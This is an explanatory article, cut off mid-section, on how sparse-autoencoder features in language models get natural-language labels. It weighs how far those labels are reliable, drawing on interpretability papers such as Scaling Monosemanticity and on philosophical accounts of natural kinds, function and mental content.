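# Purpose-relative concepts and the reliability of feature labels in AI interpretability

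## What a feature is and how it gets a label

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often split a network's internal activity into parts, called features, and give each one a label, which is a short description in ordinary language such as "plural nouns" or "deception". They and others use these labels to navigate a model, explain why it gave a certain answer, and check it for dangerous tendencies. A label's reliability depends partly on whether it names a purpose-relative category, one whose boundary or importance depends on what its users want to do with it, as the category "weed" depends on what a gardener is trying to grow. Such a label may carry information about the network, the interests of whoever wrote it, or both.

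*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described millions of features extracted from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers gave one of them the now well-known label "Golden Gate Bridge". Nearly all the passages that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. It also responded to the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to images of the bridge, although the researchers had trained their extraction method only on text. When they set the feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded more weakly to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and various monuments.

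To understand what a researcher asserts by giving a feature a particular name, one has to know what the feature is apart from that name.

### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers tried for years to name individual neurons, which are the single entries in these lists. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond in several unrelated contexts, so no short name fits them. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

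One proposed cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. The directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as few features are present at once.

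Bricken and colleagues also show with a small calculation that mixed neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in A and splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both A and B, although it is harder to name.

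Researchers therefore look for better units than neurons, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. Write x for the activations at one token. The SAE first computes a list f of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned constants, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so that each feature is either silent or active with some positive strength. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations from f:

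x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. The set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and the number of directions is its width. From here on, a feature means one of these directions together with its pattern of responses.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

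loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, each multiplied by the length of its direction dᵢ, so that the SAE cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for fewer active features. Templeton and colleagues used this loss with λ = 5 to train three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many newer designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes designs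 such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, and JumpReLU, which learns the threshold above which a feature counts as active.

Neither term of the loss refers to meaning. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a proxy for the interpretability they wanted, and say they do not know how to tell whether the balance between accuracy and sparsity was right. At the end of training, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was direction number 31,164,353 in the widest dictionary and did not yet have a name.

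### Automatic labelling

Nobody can read through the responses of 34 million features, so language models now write most labels. The practice began with neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. A typical label is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*). Most of the labels were poor by the project's own measure, and fewer than 1% of the neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

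Later that year Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features, with Claude as the labeler, and obtained much better scores than for neurons. A human annotator who did not know which were features and which were neurons also found a specific and consistent hypothesis for the typical feature, but none for the typical neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) then introduced an open pipeline that can label a million features for about $200.

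Their pipeline has three steps. First, they run 10 million tokens of text through the model and its SAE and record where each feature is active. Second, for each feature, they show 40 of the passages that activate it, each 32 tokens long, to a labeler, Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens emphasised and their strengths listed. The labeler writes a label, a short description of what the passages have in common. Many other projects show only the top-activating examples, the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Third, another language model, the judge, receives the label and a fresh set of passages and predicts from the label alone how the feature behaves on them.

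The judge's task depends on the type of score. For a simulation score, the method of Bills and colleagues, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. For a detection score, the judge reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature. For a fuzzing score, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, where the label is about positions in American football, the judge should accept a mark around "running backs" but reject one around "about" in a sentence on coaches.

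An invented example shows how detection works and how much it depends on the passages. Suppose a feature is active on five of ten passages and has two candidate labels.

| Passages (invented) | Feature active? | Judge's answer with the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" | Judge's answer with the label "famous bridges and landmarks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that name the bridge | Yes, strongly | Yes | Yes |
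| One about Alcatraz | Yes, weakly | No | Yes |
| One about a suspension bridge in Lisbon | Yes, weakly | No | Yes |
| One about orange towers in the San Francisco fog | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four about tax, cookery, football and chess | No | No | No |

With the narrow label, the judge gets seven of the ten passages right. It picks four passages, three of which activate the feature (a precision of 0.75), and finds three of the five active passages (a recall of 0.6). With the broad label it gets nine right, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1. If we replace the two weakly activating passages with two more that name the bridge, both labels score nine out of ten, and the test no longer separates them, although the feature is the same. Someone who cares mainly about the feature's strong responses, which according to Templeton and colleagues have the most effect on the model's behaviour, has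 reason to prefer the second test and may keep the narrow label. Someone who wants to know everything that activates the feature will prefer the first.

Labels with high scores can also have large errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the best GPT-2 labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, the labels covered only half of the strings that activated their neurons.

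### Four claims in one label

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" can stand for as many as four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The most modest claim is about what activates the feature. It has two parts. Specificity means that when the feature is active, the bridge is in the text, and sensitivity means that when the bridge is in the text, the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues could measure both for a feature they labelled "Arabic script", because a computer can recognise the script mechanically. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Sensitivity was lower, as the feature was often inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different feature was active instead. No such mechanical check exists for the bridge. Templeton and colleagues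 had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it), and the strong activations scored high. They report more trouble with sensitivity, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias. Their evidence for specificity is therefore better than their evidence for sensitivity.

A name can also describe what the feature does to the model's output. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and the passages that activate it would look the same in either case. Some features make sense only when their effect on the output is known. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline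 of Paulo and colleagues, describes one that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks. The labeler could not interpret it until it was shown that the feature made "her", "she" and "herself" more likely as the next word. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the evidence of its effect on output is the experiment in which the model identified itself as the bridge. The effect fits the name, though the researchers produced it by setting the feature to ten times the highest strength they had observed in ordinary text.

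A reader may also assume that a label describes only one feature. Templeton and colleagues list the five features that respond most strongly to the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". Besides the well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature, there is one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. A hasty label could fit several of these. Templeton and colleagues compare labels to a "variable name", which a programmer gives to a quantity in order to find it again, and such a name is of little use if many things share it. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that 722 features labelled by hand by experts had only 235 different labels among them, and that 101 of the features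 were labelled "plural nouns". A detection score does not measure this overlap, because the judge never sees the other features.

The most ambitious claim is that the model represents the concept named, for example that Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge as such. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, include this claim in their definition of a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. Bricken and colleagues are more careful and leave open whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They do take some encouragement from finding very similar features in a second model they trained from a different random start.

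A second feature from Claude 3 Sonnet shows how researchers arrive at such a concept. Templeton and colleagues noticed that it responded to a misspelt variable in Python code. To check whether it was a feature for Python, they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and it responded there too. To check whether it was a feature for typing errors, they tried a misspelling in ordinary English, and it did not respond. It then responded to a division by zero and to invalid input, and they settled on "code error". These tests could rule out only the alternatives that somebody had thought of. The feature might still match a different concept, perhaps one for which English has no word, a possibility that OpenAI also raises for its neurons. The bridge feature's weak responses leave similar uncertainty about its label. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may be expressing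 low confidence that the bridge is present, that the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or that the name may be slightly wrong.

### Choices made before the label

Researchers' choices determine much of what a label can be before anyone writes it. Templeton and colleagues studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. They also chose the width of the dictionary, which determines which concepts can have their own features. A single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Roughly, a concept gets its own feature if it appears in the training text more than once every N tokens, where N is the number of features in use. A concept mentioned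 once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary of about a billion features.

The text corpus also limits labels, because a labeler can only describe responses that the corpus provokes. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never became active in their sample of web text. The figure fell to 1% when they used text closer to the SAE's training data. Feldhus and Kopf list labeling projects that have used general web pages, chatbot logs, and physics papers, and a feature probably would not look the same in all three.

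The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the top-activating examples were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature responded to, while labels based on its whole range of responses covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Their passages were 32 tokens long, too short to show a pattern that develops over a page. Short labels also leave little room for exceptions. OpenAI asked for short labels, and the experts in McCann's data used about three words on average. According to Feldhus and Kopf, changing the prompt or the labeler can also change the description.

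Scoring comes last, but it can still shape the labels. Paulo and colleagues propose using scores to tune the labelling process and to train better labelers. A label that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and less well on detection, so a team that tunes its pipeline on fuzzing scores will end up with somewhat different labels from a team that tunes on detection scores.

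Some of these choices depend on the researchers' budget, and others on what they hoped to find. Linguists studying the same model might have cared most about the feature for the word "bridge" across languages, and chosen their corpus, examples and vocabulary to highlight it. Their labels and those of Templeton and colleagues could all be true. Do such choices only determine which true description researchers write down, or do they make the researchers' purposes part of the claim, so that "Golden Gate Bridge" is partly a statement about what the researchers were looking for?

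## Philosophical arguments about categories that depend on a purpose

Philosophers have long disputed whether people discover the categories they use or create them for their own ends. A natural kind is a category that matches a division in the world that would exist even if nobody cared about it. Gold and electrons are the usual examples. Philosophers call purpose-relative categories such as "weed" interest-relative kinds. The dispute matters for feature labels because a label puts the passages that activate a feature into a category, and often implies that the model has that category too. The labeler's interests can affect these claims in several ways, most of which leave the label true.

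### Examples do not settle the category

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument that evidence alone cannot pick out a category. Goodman (1984) calls an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far and found green is therefore also grue. The same rules of inference lead from this evidence to both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue", yet the two hypotheses differ on the color of every emerald that nobody examines before that time. Examining more emeralds before then does not help decide between the hypotheses, since each new green one fits both.

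Goodman's solution is that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions, and they have not used "grue" that way. In his view, a category can be right or wrong for drawing inferences, though not true or false, and entrenchment makes it right.

A labeler who looks at 40 passages has the same problem. "The Golden Gate Bridge" may fit all of them, but so would "the Golden Gate Bridge in passages of up to 32 tokens, and tax law in longer ones". New passages rule out some rival labels but never all of them, so labelers fall back on familiar words. Entrenchment supports these words less well than it supports "green", which has a long record in predictions about stones. "Plural nouns" has a long record in grammar but a very short one in predictions about directions in a network's activations. The grue argument does not show that a labeler's purposes determine the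 choice of label, because habit could determine it just as well.

### Categories built for a goal

Some categories exist because of a goal. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people put together as they need them, such as "things to take from one's home during a fire", which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. Ordinary categories follow clusters of properties that occur together. For example, an animal with feathers is likely to fly and build nests. The fire category cuts across such clusters, because it groups a dog with a stereo and leaves out wild mammals, which share many more properties with the dog.

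Barsalou tested whether these categories have better and worse examples, as "fruit" and "furniture" do. In one experiment people saw six items at a time, picked out those that belonged to a category such as "things that could fall on your head", and ranked all six by how well they fitted. The differences in fit were as marked as in ordinary categories. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, later research found that the two types of category differ in what makes an example a good one. A typical bird resembles other birds, whereas a typical diet food comes close to an ideal, zero calories, that hardly any food reaches. Ideals also affect ordinary categories, so that people judge vegetables partly by how nutritious they are. A goal-based category can also become common enough to get its own word. "Food", for example, groups apples, salmon and bread because people can eat them.

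A familiar word and clear best examples are therefore poor evidence that a category doesn't depend on anyone's goals. This is a problem for labelers, who often see only a feature's top-activating examples. A mixture of threats, flattery and forged letters may look like an obvious group only to someone who is searching for manipulation.

A category that serves a goal can still be real. In *Are Whales Fish?*, John Dupré argues that everyday classifications may be as objective as biological ones, though people make them for different reasons. He has called this position promiscuous realism because it accepts many overlapping ways of dividing the same things. Biologists have no reason to group together all the species that cooks call onions, but presumably objective facts about those plants make them good for flavouring stews. The cook's interest explains why the word exists but doesn't affect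 which plants flavour a stew well.

Dupré also doubts that science settles as many questions of classification as people think. People don't ordinarily call dolphins whales, although toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales. Fish are usually defined as cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, but some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only 10% of its oxygen through its gills. He concludes that whales are not fish today simply because educated speakers have stopped calling them fish.

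### Choosing what to predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view of a similar case. It argues that a list is a guess about which things belong together, and that the guess can be wrong. Someone who lists "salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins, trout" therefore cannot defend the list as correct by definition on the grounds that people may list whatever they like. Yudkowsky's more convincing example is an imaginary early scientist who groups lightning and compasses with hypnosis, then known as "animal magnetism", and leaves out light. The grouped things have no common cause, so a search for one explanation of how they all work would fail. The dolphins are a weaker example because, as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares points out in a passage quoted in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021), all mammals would be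 fish if common descent defined "fish".

Zack Davis, in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), expresses the disagreement mathematically. Suppose a number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The best guess is 4.5, and the expected squared error, the average squared distance between the guess and the number, is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. Learning whether it is above or below 4.5 also provides one bit. But learning "odd" or "even" reduces the expected squared error only to 5, while learning "low" or "high" reduces it to 1.25, because low numbers are close to each other and odd numbers are spread out.

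This calculation assumes that size is what matters. If the question were whether a group of people could split into pairs, "odd" and "even" would be the useful categories. Davis acknowledges this in the discussion under the post, where the choice of what counts as similar is described as "doing all the work".

A second example separates the choice of what to predict from the choice of category boundaries. A factory sorts objects, most of which are either blue, egg-shaped and full of vanadium, or red, cube-shaped and without vanadium. Davis compares compact categories, which follow these two clusters, with irregular ones, whose boundaries cut through the clusters. The figures are expected squared errors.

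| What the user wants to predict | Without a category | With compact categories | With irregular categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape and vanadium | 13.63 | 1.38 | 4.12 |
| Shape and vanadium only | 6.94 | 0.69 | 1.81 |

A user who does not care about colour gets different numbers, but the compact categories are better in both rows. So people's values determine what they want to predict, and the data determine which boundary predicts it best. "Poison" is another such category. A chemist with no interest in human health would have no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. If the chemist does care about human health, human biochemistry determines which substances belong in the category. Theobromine, a compound in chocolate, is harmless to people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog.

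Somebody might still prefer an irregular boundary. In Davis's story, the engineer who programs the sorting system also owns part of the supplier, which earns $2 for each object classified as containing vanadium and $1 for each of the others. Widening the vanadium category slightly would earn the supplier more money but make the factory's predictions worse. Davis calls this deception. One commenter objects that nobody is deceived if the engineer announces the new boundary. Another argues that any motive can be described as an interest in prediction. If a friend sells devices that make people hallucinate a fire, then "things our friend wants us to call fireplaces" is also a property that someone might want to predict. Davis answers that such a category is "thin", because people who know that a thing belongs to it can't infer anything else about the thing.

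This reply's test also applies to feature labels. A label should allow predictions beyond the examples that prompted it. A safety team that gets credit for finding dangerous features would have an incentive much like the engineer's, and might stretch "deception" to cover jokes and fiction. If the stretched label then failed to predict anything else about the feature, the failure would show that the label carried little information.

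### Kinds held together by causes

Realist philosophers of science explain why some categories pass this test. Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Individual members may lack some of the properties. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger, since descent, interbreeding and development keep most of its other properties in place. Boyd also held that kinds depend partly on their users, because a kind is natural for a particular field of inquiry if using it lets people in that field draw inferences that fit the causes at work.

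Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* (2013), gives a similar defense of the kinds that science discovers. Interests lead scientists to study some causal patterns and ignore others, but a category's legitimacy depends on what it helps them explain and predict. Kinds may also cut across each other. An ecologist can class tapeworms and mistletoe together as parasites while a taxonomist classes tapeworms as animals and mistletoe as a plant, and both can be right. Khalidi's view is close to Dupré's here, though for Khalidi a place in everyday life is not enough to justify a category.

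Evidence can also force people to revise their categories, which would be hard to explain if categories reflected only interests. Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, gives the example of planets. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets because they moved against the fixed stars. Modern astronomers have removed both and added Earth, Uranus and Neptune. Astronomers proposed Neptune to explain disturbances in the orbit of Uranus, and a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. They found Neptune, but Vulcan turned out not to exist. Feature labels can likewise cover too much or too little, or name something that is not there.

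A difficulty for Boyd's account is that someone has to decide where the mechanisms that hold kinds together begin and end. Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that causal facts alone do not decide this. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and what researchers want to explain helps determine which parts they should include. Heart muscle, for instance, belongs to the mechanism that moves blood. The brainstem, which adjusts the heart rate, belongs to it if researchers want to explain how blood flow keeps up with exercise, but may not if they want to explain only how a beating heart pushes blood along. Once they have chosen the phenomenon, however, experiments can show whether a given part contributes to it.

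In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about neural networks. They reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and say that the best level of description depends largely on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how the model generalises, or detect deception. If they are right, neither dictionary is necessarily wrong when a single "San Francisco" feature in a small dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower features in a large one, because each may suit a different purpose.

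Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, maintain that a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the model's actual activations. This definition excludes explanations that reach the right output by the wrong steps, but it constrains the names researchers give to directions much less. If two researchers agree on all the activations and one calls a direction "bridges" where the other calls it "river crossings", their explanations match the model equally well. A network could therefore have one correct computational structure and more than one acceptable set of labels.

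### What the heart is for

Some labels, such as "deception detector", describe what a part is for as well as what it responds to. The names of circuits, which are groups of connected model parts, often do this too. Philosophers have two main accounts of what it means to claim that a part is for something.

Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan developed a historical version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), in which a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that caused them to be reproduced. Robert Cummins argued instead in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system, and that the analyst chooses which capacity to explain.

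The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. For Wright and Millikan, pumping is its function, because animals with hearts survived and reproduced thanks to the movement of their blood. The sound is a by-product, even if it is useful to a doctor. For Cummins, the heart's function depends on which capacity we want to explain. A physiologist explaining how the body delivers oxygen will say that the heart functions as a pump, and ignore the sound. But when we explain how a doctor with a stethoscope can recognise a faulty valve, the larger system includes the doctor, and the sound has a function in it.

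The accounts also differ over a heart that has stopped working. Wright and Millikan can say that its function is still to pump and that it is failing to do so. Cummins has more trouble saying this, since the heart no longer contributes to circulation. His account does better with a heart that formed by a freak accident and had no ancestors. That heart would have a function as soon as it pumped blood around a body, whereas Millikan's account would give it none. Cummins lets the analyst choose which question to ask, but on either account, whether a heart pumps depends on its behaviour and not on the analyst.

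Training gives a network something like a history of selection, since it adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. If training strengthened a direction because it helped the model predict text about lies, then tracking lies could be the direction's function on a historical account. But researchers train the SAE separately from the model, so its dictionary might include a direction that is useful for reconstruction but that the original model never used. To establish a historical function, researchers would need evidence about the original model and its training.

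An auditor who follows Cummins can ask how a feature contributes to the model's capacity to write a convincing lie, or to the audit team's capacity to catch one. A feature could be an excellent warning sign of a lie without helping to produce it, just as the heart's sound can reveal a faulty valve without moving any blood. The label "deception feature" would then describe the feature's use in the audit well but its role in the model poorly.

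### Three ways a purpose enters a label

A feature's label can depend on a purpose. Suppose a feature responds to passages about arsenic, cyanide and hemlock, and the model is more likely to produce the word "victim" next whenever the feature is active.

A toxicologist might label a feature "poisons", while an engineer who studies the model's output might label the same feature "predicts the word 'victim'". This is purpose in selection, where labelers' purposes lead them to choose different descriptions from those that are true. Both labels can be completely true, because their truth depends on the feature's behaviour and not on why someone chose them. But they can be incomplete, since someone who wants to know how the feature affects the output won't learn that from "poisons".

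Suppose the feature also responds to warnings about chocolate. A vet will count these as passages about poison, while a toxicologist who deals only with people will treat them as exceptions. Their different purposes give the category different boundaries. The label "poisons" can still be true. If the toxicologist specifies "poisonous to people in ordinary amounts", there is a fact about which substances qualify, and anyone can check whether the feature's responses match. But if the toxicologist leaves the purpose unstated, a vet who relies on the label will make wrong predictions about chocolate, even though the toxicologist made no mistake about which substances poison people.

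The toxicologist might go further and say that the model has the concept of poison, meaning that it groups these passages because the substances do harm. But the feature may instead follow a style of crime writing in which arsenic, cyanide and hemlock often appear. This would be purpose in attribution, where the labeler credits the model with a concept that the labeler cares about but the model lacks. Such a label is false because it is a claim about how the model works, which the labeler's purpose cannot change. The mistake can be easy to miss, since every passage may still be about poison, and so the label may do well on tests that use similar passages. If the model does have the concept, the label is correct, even if the toxicologist found it only by looking for poison everywhere.

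When two people label the same feature differently, neither is necessarily wrong. They may have described different true things about the feature or drawn a category's boundary in different places, or one of them may have misdescribed the model. Asking them to state their purposes can resolve the first two cases, but only evidence about the model can settle whether it has the concept a label names.

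### Whether capable models share human categories

False attributions would be rare if every capable learner learned roughly the same categories as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts something close to this. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer needs only each gear's angle of rotation to predict what a gearbox will do. When balls bounce in a closed box, their chaotic motion soon erases all information about the starting state except the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

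The hypothesis claims that most physical systems allow such short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones. In a comment on Davis's post, Wentworth adds that natural concepts are roughly discrete. If "tree" captures what trees have in common with little extra information, then no slightly different concept captures it equally well. This would help explain how people can learn a word from a few examples and agree on its meaning, when in principle countless other meanings would fit those examples.

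Wentworth presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim and wrote that researchers did not yet have the tools to test it. As a reader commented on Wentworth's post, different languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though human brains are all nearly alike, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also looks more plausible for trees and gears than for "food" or "poison", whose members have little in common apart from their effects on living bodies.

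A language model might acquire even these categories because it learns from text that people wrote, and it would predict that text badly if it ignored the distinctions people draw. Human labels may therefore fit language models quite well even if the general hypothesis is false. For the same reason, a close match between language models and people is weak evidence that learners with other training data would share the same concepts. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in two small language models, but this is even weaker evidence because the models differed only in their random starting points.

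In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the opposite premise, that people and machines divide up the world differently even where their concepts seem to coincide. Their main example of a concept that people lacked is a pattern that they suggest may have led to the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts. Hewitt and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers extracted concepts new to human chess from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

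For such cases, Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words. They discuss a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity matched human judgements of positive and negative sentiment reasonably well. They would write its concept as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. The new word lets researchers refer to the neuron's concept without claiming that it is the human one. This helps guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one hopes to find, and so against a researcher's purpose influencing which concept they attribute to the neuron.

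As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues taught language models new words without changing the models' existing weights. One word controlled the length of responses, another made them more varied, and a third stood for whatever the model itself treats as a good response. The experiment shows that a new word can be used to control a model's behaviour, but not that existing words are inadequate. Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, and only the third word stands for a concept of the model's own.

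Hewitt and colleagues also argue against the view that models will become more like people as they improve. Meaningless changes to a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, in ways that people cannot follow. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machines and people to widen again as machines overtake people, although it may have appeared to close while machines were catching up. They concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept if the description can be long, so their case is strongest against short labels, such as the three-word ones that human experts typically write for features. A longer description that spells out the exceptions might capture a machine concept without any new vocabulary, and a new word needs such a description anyway before readers can understand it.

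Wentworth and Hewitt's team could agree on every passage that activates the sentiment neuron and still disagree about whether it represents sentiment. To resolve that disagreement, they would need an account of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

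## Philosophical theories of what an internal state represents

Suppose a feature is active on every passage in a sample that mentions coffee, and on no others. The label "coffee" fits the sample, but so does "the letters 'coff'", because every passage that contains the word contains the letters. A passage about a coffin would show whether the feature follows the letters. But if the feature is active there, it might represent the letters, or it might represent coffee and be active on "coffin" by mistake. Choosing between these answers requires a theory of content, an account of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another.

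### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the state that carries the content, from its content, what the state is about. On a street map, the lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online essay, gives examples from a 2020 paper on image models by Chris Olah and colleagues. In "Features are connected by weights", the features are parts of a network, but in "dog related features, including heads", they are parts of a dog.

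A feature in an SAE's dictionary is at best a vehicle for content, and its label is a hypothesis about what that content is. Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent things in the world or only patterns in how people use words. The label "coffee" doesn't answer this question, because it could refer to the drink or to the word.

### Correlation

According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes part of the first of four conditions for representation. For a state R and a property Z, it is

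I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

H(Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether Z is present, and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state of R.

In an invented set of 16 passages, eight mention coffee and the other eight do not contain the letters "coff". A feature that is active on exactly the coffee passages carries 1 bit of information about coffee and 1 bit about the letters, so mutual information cannot distinguish the two labels. If passages about coffins replace two of the other eight, and the feature is active on those too, it carries 0.95 bits about the letters but only 0.55 bits about coffee.

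In the wider sample, the feature matches the letters better, but it also carries information about coffee, and probably about breakfast and office life. If a state represented whatever it matches best, it could never be wrong. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that it is a cat. If her state represents whatever causes it, it must represent "a cat or a small fox", and her belief is true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another "or" to the content.

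Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known informational theory, defined "indicating" so strictly that a state can indicate only what is actually there. To allow for error, he later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, whether or not it succeeds. He also found a difficulty with this proposal, because a state's function can have more than one plausible description. Some ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment that suits them. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate where the safe sediment is, they misrepresent its location in this case, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they represent it correctly.

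The letters "coff" correspond to the magnetic field, and coffee corresponds to the sediment. Dretske responded in 1986 that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature partly fits this description, because it responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures. But a feature that detected only a long list of names and visual patterns would respond the same way. Philosophers also still dispute whether learning solves the problem.

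On an informational theory, the evidence for a label is a strong correlation, over varied inputs, between the feature and what the label names. Detection scores measure this correlation, and so do probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the connection between probes and informational theories with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The labeler's purposes do not affect the correlations in a given set of passages. But when a feature correlates with several things, correlation alone does not determine which of them the label should name, so a labeler may choose the most useful one.

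### Function and the frog

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, usually understood historically as what evolution or learning preserved it for. The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue when its visual system detects a small, dark, moving object. In a pond, such objects are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a small pellet flicked past it. Its internal state might represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing.

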